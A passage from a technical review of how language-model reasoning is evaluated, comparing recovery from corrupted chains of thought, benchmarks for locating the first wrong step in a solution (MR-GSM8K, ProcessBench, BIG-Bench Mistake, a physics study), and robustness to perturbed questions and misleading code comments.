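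The slopes are rough, partly because the companies behind the closed models don't publish parameter counts. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed sizes between 500 billion and 2 trillion for the Claude, Gemini and large GPT models. The large models also had different training from the small ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of training and size. Some of the questions behind the figures for changed units don't specify a unit, so a model can give the right duration in seconds and still be marked wrong.

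The results on arithmetic errors make the low GASP scores easier to believe. After one false equation, Ministral 3B answered only 22% of the problems correctly and Gemma 3 4B 39%. The 8-billion-parameter models did better, with 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for Ministral 8B, far above Qwen3-8B's 14.7% in the GASP paper. Part of that difference may be because the errors in *Fragile Thoughts* are easier to notice. A program chose the wrong results, and some are absurd, such as 40 − 7 = 89. The errors are also in a solution the model didn't write, and most models correct such errors more easily than their own.

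Which model wrote the rest of the prefix seems to matter less. Von Recum and colleagues had R1-Qwen-1.5B continue altered chains of thought written by the much stronger QwQ-32B. R1-Qwen-1.5B's majority score was 67.1% on those chains and 65.3% on its own.

### Length and position

Length can't explain why the GASP scores are so much lower, because the GASP insertion is shorter relative to the chain of thought. Position doesn't explain it either. Both papers cut at the very start and at three or four later points. Recovery was worst at the start, where Li and Goyal measured 44.0% for R1-Qwen-1.5B, 61.5% for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 71.0% for Qwen3-8B. Those rates are still three to five times the published GASP scores, so a large gap would remain even if the GASP evaluation had made every cut at the start.

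Both factors may help explain why von Recum and colleagues report higher rates than Li and Goyal. The two papers share five models, and both insert the opening of an off-topic chain of thought. Only Li and Goyal insert it before the model has done any reasoning of its own, so the middle column below excludes that position.

| Model | Li and Goyal, all positions (%) | Li and Goyal, without the start (%) | Von Recum and colleagues, unrelated opening (%) |
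|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 60.6 | 64.8 | 84.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 73.5 | 79.8 | 97.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 81.4 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 69.8 | 82.0 | 97.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.7 | 86.4 | 90.9 |

Leaving out the start closes 4 to 12 points of the gap and leaves 4 to 20, depending on the model. Length is the obvious candidate for the rest, since one test inserts a single sentence and the other a fifth of a chain of thought, but the evidence is mixed. Doubling Li and Goyal's passage lowered R1-Qwen-1.5B's score by about 14 points but did not lower R1-Qwen-32B's, although R1-Qwen-32B has one of the larger gaps in the table. Going from a sentence to a fifth of a chain may lower scores even where a further doubling does not, but neither paper tested that step.

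The phrase "Wait. Let me think", which Li and Goyal put before the digression, may also help explain why recovery rates differ. In a separate test on the logic puzzles, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after the unrelated opening, which raised the majority score by an average of 20.5 points at the 10% cut. Nobody has measured the effect of putting "Wait" before the digression.

### Choice of problems

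The GASP paper uses GSM8K, which has the easiest problems of the three tests, so its recovery rate would be the highest if only difficulty mattered. But its filter checks problems against only the model being tested, so it lets through harder problems than Li and Goyal's filter, which all 15 of their models had to pass.

Li and Goyal also reported recovery rates under a filter close to GASP's, testing each model on a separate set of questions that it had solved in all eight attempts. Recovery was 58.9% for R1-Qwen-1.5B, 73.3% for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B. The choice of filter therefore accounts for 2 to 9 points of gaps that range from 48 to 71 points.

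Subject matter can have a larger effect. After one wrong step at the 30% cut, R1-Qwen-1.5B succeeded 85.1% of the time on von Recum and colleagues' mathematics problems and 63.4% of the time on their logic puzzles. Subject matter could also make GSM8K unusually hard to recover on, even though its problems are easy. Its solutions are short chains of arithmetic, so a wrong number may carry through to the answer with few later steps to expose it. Testing this would require applying the same corruption to GSM8K and to harder mathematics.

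One of the GASP figures is also hard to reconcile with the others. Before training, Qwen3-8B's recoverability on all of GSM8K, without the filter, was 7.2%. If the model recovers on 14.7% of the problems that pass the filter, those problems can make up at most 49% of the set, because a larger share would by itself push the overall figure above 7.2%. For its clean accuracy to be 84.9%, the model would then have to solve the other half about 70% of the time, while still failing the filter's test of four attempts on those problems. That is possible but would be odd on grade-school arithmetic.

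### Token limits

A model that notices an error and starts again needs enough tokens to finish, and Li and Goyal's limit of 32,000 is usually enough. During GASP training, Li and colleagues cap each continuation at 1,024 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. They don't say what limit they used in the evaluation.

The clean scores give some reason to suspect a tight limit in the GASP evaluation as well. In the GASP paper, R1-Qwen-1.5B gets 58.7% of GSM8K right and Qwen3-8B gets 84.9%. Li and Goyal report 84.2% and 97.3% for the same models on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. Something in the GASP evaluation seems to have lowered the scores even without corruption. A short limit would do that, but so might the prompt, which required the answer in a special format. Li and Goyal used no system prompt.

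Even so, a limit of 1,024 tokens probably would not produce recovery rates of 12% to 15% by itself. A problem passes the filter only if the model finishes it within the limit four times in a row. In von Recum and colleagues' results, a wrong step lengthened R1-Qwen-1.5B's reasoning by 32% on average. The same increase would bring a 700-token chain of thought to about 925 tokens, which leaves room for a short answer. The limit would mainly cut off chains that were already close to it or that grew far more than average. Models also score above 95% on the same evaluation after GASP training, so recovery within the limit is possible, although that training rewarded them for finishing within 1,024 tokens.

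### Averages, majorities and ratios

The scoring rule can change a result without any change in the model's behavior. Suppose that each continuation has a 75% chance of reaching the right answer. The average score is then 75%. Under the majority rule, a problem counts as recovered if the number of correct continuations, $K$, is at least five out of eight. The chance of that is

$$P(K \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k}\, 0.75^{k}\, 0.25^{8-k} \approx 0.89$$

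so the same model scores about 89%. The rule works in the other direction for weak models, and a 40% chance per continuation gives a majority score of only 17%. Real problems vary, which shrinks the difference. If a model always recovers on three quarters of the problems and never on the rest, both rules give 75%.

However, differences in scoring don't explain the conflict between the papers. Li and Goyal use averages, as does the GASP paper. The mathematics percentages quoted above from von Recum and colleagues come from their appendix, where the standard deviations match an average over single continuations, not a majority vote.

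Dividing accuracy after an error by accuracy after correct steps gives yet another number. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Ministral 3B finished 80% of the problems correctly from correct steps and 22% from steps with an arithmetic error, which can be reported as an accuracy of 22%, a loss of 58 points, or a robustness of 0.275. Ratios are useful when a model often fails even without an error. R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 87.6% after a wrong inserted step, 12 points short of 100%, but only 90.7% after a correct one. Its ratio is 0.97, so the error itself lowered accuracy very little.

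### What a recovery figure has to state

A bare recoverability percentage says very little about a model. To compare it with another, a reader needs to know:

- who or what wrote the inserted text, with examples and a check that it really is wrong or off-topic
- its length in tokens, and any words that join it to the rest
- the score at each cut position, since an average depends on whether the start is included
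- the problems and the filter, including how many clean attempts the model had to pass
- the token limit, and how many continuations reached it
- the scoring rule, and the score after a harmless insertion at the same place

The 14.7% and the 85.9% for Qwen3-8B don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The published results rule out length, position, filter and scoring as the main reason for the gap. The remaining possible causes are the subtle edits to the model's own words, the short arithmetic of GSM8K, and the unstated details of the GASP evaluation. The first two together seem the most likely cause, because a single false equation badly hurt the smallest models in *Fragile Thoughts*, but the low clean scores make the third hard to dismiss. A small experiment could separate them. All three models have public weights, so a tester could insert both a digression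 and a GASP-style edit into the same GSM8K solutions, allow 32,000 tokens to finish, and then repeat the run with 1,024.

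## Diagnosability: finding the first wrong step in a given solution

A diagnosability test puts the problem and the numbered steps of a finished solution into an ordinary prompt, so outsiders can run the test on closed models too. The model that marks the solution, called the checker, must detect that something is wrong, locate the first wrong step, and explain the error.

### Detection, localisation and explanation

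Of the three, detection is the weakest test of whether a checker has read the solution. A checker can solve the pens problem itself, get 7, and reject any solution whose answer is 9 without reading its steps.

MR-GSM8K tests whether a model can judge if a solution is correct, find the first wrong step, and explain the error. Zeng and colleagues had annotators mark 2,999 solutions by the small model MetaMath-7B, and 1,571 were faulty. An explanation earns credit only if the checker also rejected the solution and named the first wrong step. GPT-4-Turbo, the best checker in the main comparison, both missed errors and flagged correct work. It accepted a solution that calculated 11/8 of $72 as $90 instead of $99. It also rejected the equation 112 − 3x = 85, saying it should be 3x = 112 − 85, which is the same equation rearranged.

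A smaller comparison, in which people graded the explanations, shows why explanation deserves its own score.

| Checker | Right step named, out of 1,573 | Error also explained | Share of located errors explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 | 82% |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on diagnoses by GPT-4 | 327 | 99 | 30% |

Claude 2 and the trained Llama model located about the same number of errors, but Claude 2 could explain almost twice as many. Some of the errors were probably located by lucky guesses, since the solutions average only about eight steps.

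Explanations also take the most work to score. A program can compare verdicts and step numbers with the annotations, but a person or another model has to judge the explanation. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the human graders 82% of the time and marked too many explanations correct, accepting 224 from Claude 2 when the graders accepted 185. In a later conference presentation, Zeng and colleagues reported 92% agreement between authors and model.

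*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea beyond school mathematics. Its project page, *Mr.Ben*, lists 5,975 questions in subjects including physics, chemistry, logic and coding. The model again has to locate and analyse the error.

### Why flagging everything must not pay

A checker that rejects every solution catches every faulty one, so the share of faulty solutions caught is not a useful score by itself. MR-GSM8K and ProcessBench address this problem in different ways.

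The MR-GSM8K score, called MR-Score, has three parts. For detection it uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let $TP$ be the sound solutions that the checker accepts, $FN$ the sound ones it rejects, $TN$ the faulty ones it rejects and $FP$ the faulty ones it accepts. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

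The other two parts are shares of all the faulty solutions. $\text{ACC}_{\text{step}}$ is the share for which the checker names the right first step, and $\text{ACC}_{\text{reason}}$, the strictest part, is the share for which it also explains the error. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to spread the models out, and their published scores fit

$$\text{MR-Score} = 0.2\,\max(0,\text{MCC}) + 0.3\,\text{ACC}_{\text{step}} + 0.5\,\text{ACC}_{\text{reason}}$$

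ProcessBench leaves out explanations. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, compute the accuracy on faulty solutions, $a_f$, where only the exact first wrong step counts, and the accuracy on sound solutions, $a_s$, where the checker has to say that there is no error. The score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f + a_s}$$

which is zero if either accuracy is zero.

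Suppose a checker marks 100 sound and 100 faulty solutions. It accepts 80 of the sound ones and rejects 80 of the faulty ones, naming the right step in 50 and explaining the error in 40. A second checker is just as good at locating and explaining errors but rejects every solution. Its MCC is 0 divided by 0, which by convention counts as 0.

| | Careful checker | Checker that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
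| Faulty solutions rejected | 80% | 100% |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0 |
| $\text{ACC}_{\text{step}}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\text{ACC}_{\text{reason}}$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| MR-Score | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| ProcessBench $F_1$ | 0.62 | 0 |

The second checker is useless as a filter, but it keeps three quarters of the MR-Score because only a fifth of that score depends on sound solutions. The published results include a similar case. In the table below, the last column applies the ProcessBench formula to the MR-GSM8K figures, all of which are percentages.

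| Model | Sound solutions accepted | Right step named | Error also explained | MR-Score | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 | 49.4 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 11.3 | 32.9 | 18.0 | 22.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 31.1 |
| Claude3-Haiku | 70.4 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 15.3 | 27.6 |

Phi3-3.8B rejects almost nine in ten sound solutions, and its $F_1$ score is well below those of Qwen1.5-72B and Claude3-Haiku. Zeng and colleagues nonetheless cite it as a small model that performs about as well as Qwen1.5-72B, which is about twenty times its size.

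How often a checker rejects solutions also depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, two with correct solutions and one with a faulty solution, the share of faulty solutions that Claude3-Haiku rejected fell from 51.7% to 8.1%. Its $\text{ACC}_{\text{step}}$ fell from 17.2% to 2.3%, presumably because it could not name a wrong step in solutions it had accepted.

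These are old models, and scores rose quickly. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports an MR-Score of 55.6 for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, higher than GPT-4-Turbo's 50.5.

### ProcessBench scores

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from four sets, which range from the grade-school GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the errors are the models' own. At least three experts marked each solution.

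The results included both kinds of one-sided checker. On the competition problems of MATH, Llama-3.1-8B located 41.9% of the errors but accepted only 2.7% of the sound solutions, for an $F_1$ of 5.1. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 98.3% of the sound solutions but located only 3.4% of the errors, for an $F_1$ of 6.5, although the ordinary average of its two scores is about 51.

The best checker of 2024 was OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, with an average $F_1$ of 87.9 over the four sets. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, averaged 71.5 and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. Zheng and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B-Preview is competitive with GPT-4o, but they scored the open models by majority vote over eight answers and GPT-4o on a single answer. When QwQ-32B-Preview gives a single answer, always taking the most probable next token, it averages 49.1. This method may suit a reasoning model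 badly, so the fair figure could lie between 49.1 and 71.5.

Researchers still use the benchmark, mainly to test process reward models, which are trained to score each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a model trained on automatically guessed step labels had a very low $F_1$, and that the model with the best overall result had additional large-scale supervision of individual steps.

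### BIG-Bench Mistake, from GPT-4 to o3

Pessimism about language models' ability to find errors comes largely from one benchmark. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically and closing brackets in the right order (a "Dyck language"). The puzzles need no expertise, and human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the exact location of the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases.

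Tyen and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. The first asked the model to read the whole solution and name the first wrong step, the second asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn, and the third asked the model to reason in writing before each verdict. Accuracy on sound solutions fell considerably from the first method to the third. They suggest that each extra verdict is another chance to flag an error that isn't there. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, independently, it would accept a sound 12-step solution only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$).

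They also tested whether a reported mistake predicts a wrong final answer. Since 85% of the answers were wrong, a checker that always reports a mistake gets 78 on their weighted score. GPT-4, reading the whole solution at once, scored lower on three of the five tasks.

Von Recum and colleagues repeated the localisation test with reasoning models. In their table, o3 scores 88.7% on Dyck languages and 64.3% on word sorting, against 17.1% and 35.0% for GPT-4. These GPT-4 scores are from reading the whole solution at once, which was often its weakest method. The third column below instead uses GPT-4's best result from the three kinds of prompt, which slightly favours it.

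| Task | GPT-4, whole solution (%) | GPT-4, best prompt (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

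o3 still leads everywhere, by more than 40 points on Dyck languages and arithmetic but by only about one point on shuffled objects. GPT-4 also had three worked examples to follow, while the reasoning models had none.

The two Qwen3 models show better what reasoning contributes, because they are the same size and from the same family. The thinking version scores 20 to 48 points higher on the three tasks with the longest solutions, but less than one point higher on the two where solutions average about five steps. Reasoning seems to help most when solutions have many steps, although the 2.8% on word sorting is low enough that something other than error-finding may have gone wrong.

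Very few of the benchmark's solutions are sound. On logical deduction, 6 out of 300 are, so a checker could reject every sound solution and lose only two percentage points. The high scores of reasoning models are therefore weak evidence about how often they report errors in sound solutions.

### Giving the checker the right answer

Newer models make subtler mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

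Eight checkers marked the solutions without the reference answer and then with it. The prompt stated that the reference was correct and warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones accepted. The other rows cover the 107 faulty solutions.

| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
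| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| First wrong step named exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| Flag placed too late | 0.209 | 0.347 |
| Flag placed too early | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| Error missed | 0.383 | 0.165 |

When the checkers had the correct answer, they missed far fewer errors, but flags after the first wrong step rose by slightly more than flags on the step itself. We would expect this pattern if the checkers started from the wrong conclusion and worked backwards until they reached a suspicious step, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

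Much of the improvement in detection comes from comparing answers. A program that rejected a solution only when its answer differed from the reference would score 0.888 on balanced accuracy here, better than the checkers' average. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, the reference did not measurably help the checkers. The share they flagged was 8 points lower with the reference than without it, with a confidence interval from 20 points lower to 3 points higher.

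Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers the solution's own wrong answer as a false reference. The checkers' flagging rate was 66 points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a checker had named the exact wrong step when it worked without a reference. It accepted the same solution in 98 of those cases when shown the false reference, and in 2 when shown the true one.

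The false reference also affected the strongest checkers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a reference but only 19% with the false one. Real answer keys contain such errors too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the exam and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective.

Without any reference, Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eight models, flagging 72.6% of the faulty solutions and accepting 96.1% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged the most faulty solutions, 97.2%, but accepted only 7.8% of the sound ones.

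### Why discrete steps help

In all these tests, the checker receives a solution already divided into steps, and how it is divided matters. Zheng and colleagues found the line breaks in their solutions so inconsistent that they had another model redo them before annotation.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) measured how much dividing a solution into steps matters when models look for errors in their own work. In one condition, eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters wrote their reasoning one step at a time, ending each step with a marker, and later gave the number of the first wrong step. In the other, they wrote a continuous chain of thought and later quoted the wrong passage. In both conditions, the models looked for errors only in solutions already known to be wrong, so the experiment tested localisation separately from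 detection.

The test measured whether the text before the error a model named was free of mistakes. That text was free of mistakes in 60% to 80% of cases with discrete steps and in 30% to 45% with continuous text, where models tended to quote a passage after the real error. Samanta and colleagues explain that the model decides where each thought ends while it is writing, so every numbered step contains one complete claim to check. There are also fewer options when locating the error, because the model picks from a handful of step numbers instead of any stretch of a few hundred tokens.

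This measure has the same weakness as counting caught errors. A model that always blames step 1 gets a perfect score because no text comes before that step. The larger models did not do this, as most of their choices were at or near the reference step. The smaller models more often chose a step that was too late.

The comparison still can't show that the boundaries alone caused the difference, because the two conditions produced different reasoning and quoting a passage cleanly is harder than giving a number. The reference was also a consensus of three other models, which all agreed on the step in only 51% of cases. Even so, scores on numbered solutions probably overstate how well a model would find an error in a raw chain of thought.

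Detecting the error remained the harder problem for a model working alone. When the models in this study were asked once whether their own solution was right, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong solutions and 33.1% of the right ones as wrong. Whether better localisation leads to better correction is a separate question.

### When the first wrong step is in dispute

Suppose a solution to the pens problem begins "Step 1: Combine the number of packs with the number of pens in a pack. Step 2: 5 + 12 = 17." Step 2 clearly uses the wrong operation, but a strict marker might choose step 1 as the first error because "combine" already suggests addition. Both choices are defensible, but only one counts as correct under exact scoring.

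Experts often have trouble pinning down the first wrong step. In the physics study, a group of physicists and a debate between two models labelled solutions independently. When both named a wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. For ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that made it into the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts when needed and discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% overall. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but the benchmark leaves out many of the cases where the first error is hard to locate.

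Accepting a neighbouring step looks like an easy remedy, but it also makes guessing easier. Yeadon and colleagues corrected for this with

$$\text{skill} = \frac{L - L_{\text{chance}}}{1 - L_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $L$ is the share of errors located and $L_{\text{chance}}$ is the share the checker would locate if it flagged the same solutions but picked the steps at random. Without the reference answer, skill was 0.199 for exact matches and 0.201 with one step of leeway. So the checkers' low scores don't come mainly from landing one step away. Ambiguous labels do lower the scores, though. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed, exact localisation without the answer was 0.382, compared with 0.261 overall.

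A second dispute arises when the solution corrects its own mistake, as in "5 × 12 = 72. Wait, that should be 60." Yeadon and colleagues count the first false statement even if a later step corrects it, so they would mark step 1. The MR-GSM8K annotators looked for the first step that leaves the path to the right answer. Under that rule, a mistake corrected in the next line may not count as an error, so the same checker's verdict could be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

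The conflict matters more for reasoning models, which often backtrack. Of the 24 physics solutions with a right answer and a false step, 8 had the error in an abandoned approach or corrected it before the end. The stricter rule would also count a solution as faulty when the model openly recovers from a corrupted prefix.

That leaves solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Part of one physics problem was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" and gave the decrease in amplitude as the reason, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass.

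All the benchmarks here that label individual steps treat a solution with a wrong step as faulty even if its final answer is right, but a checker that only compares answers will pass it. In ProcessBench, such solutions are more common on harder problems. Among solutions with a right answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 faulty solutions have the right answer. On GSM8K only 7 of 207 do, so a checker could detect nearly all the faulty solutions there by solving the problems itself and comparing answers.

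Only 2 of the 24 errors in the physics study affected the argument for the answer itself. The rest were repaired or abandoned, or were side remarks or numerical slips too small to change the result.

### Finding the decisive failure in an agent's log

When several agents fail at a task, an engineer usually wants to know which agent's action caused the failure, and that may not be the first wrong step. Suppose one agent copies the facts of the pens problem and writes down a price of $5 a pack instead of $4. A second agent then calculates 5 × 12 = 72, and a third approves the result. The first false statement is the price, but the answer doesn't depend on the price, so correcting it would still leave the answer wrong.

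A more useful target is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{the task succeeds when step } t \text{ is corrected}\,\}$$

In this example, that step is the multiplication. Correcting the third agent's approval could also have saved the task, but that step comes later. An engineer might still prefer to repair the reviewing agent, since it could catch other errors.

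This definition is hard to apply. Someone has to correct the step, restore files and settings to their earlier state, and rerun the rest of the task, several times if the agents behave differently on each run. If the log contains two independent fatal errors, correcting either one alone still leaves the task failing, so no step meets the definition.

Yeadon and colleagues did not ask annotators to judge which error caused the wrong answer, because they expected such judgements to be less reliable. In an example from their instructions, a solution misreads a height in step 2 and makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the final number, and the correct label is step 2. Checkers trained or tested on labels like these are therefore trained or tested to find the first error, which may be trivial in a long log.

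A monitor meant to stop an agent before it does damage also has to judge each step without seeing what follows. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on the physics solutions by revealing one step at a time, and exact localisation fell from 0.261 to 0.196. DeepSeek V4 Flash raised at least one alarm on about 82% of the sound solutions, so as a monitor it would have interrupted most of them.

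## Reliability: keeping the right answer when the question is disturbed

In a reliability test, the tester disturbs only the question, so outsiders can run it on closed models too. With $N$ questions and $m$ perturbed variants of each, the basic score is

$$\text{Reliability}(M) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{ij} = a_i^*\right]$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the model's answer to variant $j$ of question $i$, and $a_i^*$ is the correct answer to the original question. The same answer key serves every variant. If an edit accidentally changes the correct answer, a model that reads the new question properly gets marked wrong.

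### The nine perturbations in RUPBench

The GASP paper takes its reliability test from RUPBench, for which Wang and Zhao produced 365,580 perturbed questions. The examples below apply each of the nine perturbations to part of the pens problem.

| Level | Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Homophones | Maya byes 5 pax of 12 pens |
| Lexical | Typos | Maya buys 5 pakcs of 12 pesn |
| Lexical | Leetspeak (symbols for letters) | M4y4 buy5 5 p4ck5 of 12 p3n5 |
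| Syntactic | It-cleft | It is Maya who buys 5 packs of 12 pens |
| Syntactic | Wh-cleft | What Maya buys is 5 packs of 12 pens |
| Syntactic | Compound variation | Although Maya buys 5 packs of 12 pens, she gives away 18 |
| Semantic | Red herring | Maya, who has taught for 9 years, buys 5 packs of 12 pens |
| Semantic | CheckList (stray handles and links) | Maya buys @schoolnews 5 packs of 12 pens |
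| Semantic | StressTest (empty truisms) | Maya buys 5 packs of 12 pens and true is true |

Averaged over seven models from 2024, leetspeak caused the largest normalised drop, at 16.3%. The two cleft constructions caused drops of about 15% each, typos 13.6% and red herrings 10.2%. Cleft sentences are ordinary English, so it is surprising that they caused a larger drop than misleading details.

Wang and Zhao conclude that larger models are generally more robust. In their results, the average relative drop in accuracy is 10.0% for GPT-4o and 16.3% for the small model Phi-3-mini. Much of that difference comes from one dataset, NumerSense, where the model fills in a missing number from zero to ten or the word "no". Phi-3-mini's accuracy there fell from 66.4% to about 4%, which is worse than guessing among the 12 permitted answers and looks more like a problem with the answer format than a failure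 of reasoning. Without NumerSense, the average drops are 9.2% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Phi-3-mini. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, still has the largest drop, at 16.6%.

### Edits that change the answer

Some benchmarks change the answer on purpose. *VarBench* (2024) replaces the values in a problem with new ones, to catch models that have memorised published solutions. If Maya buys 7 packs instead of 5, each pupil gets 11 pens, and the tester needs a new answer key. *MATH-Perturb* goes further, with a set of "hard" edits after which the original solution steps no longer apply. A hard edit of the pens problem might be to ask how many packs Maya must buy for each pupil to get at least 10 pens. Finding the answer, 7 packs, requires working backwards and rounding up. A model may fail such a question only because it is harder, so the failure is weak evidence that the model is unreliable.

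Edits cause trouble when a tester wrongly assumes they are harmless. Suppose a paraphrase changes "shares the rest equally among 6 pupils" to "shares the rest equally with 6 pupils". Maya may now get a share too, in which case the 42 pens go to seven people and each pupil gets 6 instead of 7. Both readings give a whole number, so the ambiguity doesn't show up in the arithmetic.

Checking the edits reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ten people reviewed the RUPBench perturbations, and an edit could pass with six approvals. Wang and Zhao warn that some edits may still introduce subtle ambiguities. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) scored how similar in meaning each question was to its perturbed version, and had people and a language model check the paraphrases. A similarity score alone would probably miss the change from "among" to "with", because the sentences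 are otherwise identical.

Edits to names and other incidental details have a longer history. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) groups RUPBench with GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark of reworked school problems. Both benchmarks are now useful mainly for their designs, since the models tested on them are several generations old.

### Four scores from the same answers

Suppose two models, A and B, answer five questions in their clean form and in four perturbed variants. Each cell in this invented table lists the models that answered correctly.

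| Question | Clean | Typos | Wh-cleft | Leetspeak | Red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | A |
| 4 | A, B | neither | B | neither | B |
| 5 | neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |

Each model gets 4 of the 5 clean questions right and 12 of the 20 perturbed ones. The relative drop, which Wang and Zhao call the performance drop rate, is

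$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on perturbed questions}}{\text{clean accuracy}} = 1 - \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.25$$

for both. The models differ on two other measures.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on perturbed questions | 60% | 60% |
| Relative drop | 25% | 25% |
| Questions right in every perturbed variant | 60% | 20% |
| Accuracy on the worst variant | 60% | 40% |

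Model A's failures are concentrated in two questions, which it gets wrong however the tester disturbs them. Model B gets at least one variant wrong on four of the five questions, and it is especially weak when irrelevant details are added. If users phrase the same question in many different ways, B will give at least one of them a wrong answer on more questions than A will.

The share of questions that a model answers correctly in every variant depends heavily on the number of variants, so the score can't be interpreted without that number. A model with a 95% chance of answering each variant correctly, independent of the others, would get all nine RUPBench variants right only 63% of the time ($0.95^9 \approx 0.63$).

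The relative drop can also mislead when clean accuracies differ. In RUPBench's GSM8K results, GPT-4o fell from 94.1% on the clean questions to about 73% on the perturbed ones, a relative drop of 22.5%. Llama3-8B fell from 76.7% to about 63%, a relative drop of 18.2%. Llama3-8B seems more robust by this measure, even though GPT-4o answered more of the perturbed questions correctly.

### Two other meanings of "reliability"

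"Reliability" often refers to getting the same result on repeated runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) measures how much quality and cost vary when the same model repeats the same task with the same prompt. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as when a model always answers 9 to the pens problem, where the correct answer is 7. Even a model that answers 7 on every run of the original question may fail when the question is disturbed.

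Run-to-run variation can also be mistaken for a lack of robustness, as it can with the clean-solved subset. RUPBench avoids most of this variation by having the model always pick its most probable next token. When a model samples its answers instead, a fair comparison needs as many runs of the clean question as there are perturbed variants.

In a third sense, a reliable model makes no errors on easy questions. Testers first have to verify the answer keys, because when a model gets 98% right, wrong keys could account for much of the remaining 2%. This test measures accuracy on unaltered questions, so a model could score 100% and still do badly on questions full of typos.

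### Misleading comments in code

Programs make good test material because a tester can check an altered program by running it, which is a much firmer check than a reviewer's opinion. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,279 questions about short Python programs, mostly asking what a program outputs for a given input. They then disturbed the programs and ran each new version to confirm that it still worked.

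Some edits changed the structure, by renaming variables, rewriting conditions in a roundabout way or adding code that never runs. Others added false comments, false printed messages, or plausible hints pointing to a wrong result. The pens problem with such a hint could look like this:

```python
def share(packs, size, given, pupils):
    # Gifts don't affect the total, so this returns 10
    return (packs * size - given) // pupils
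```

For 5 packs of 12, 18 pens given away and 6 pupils, the program still returns 7.

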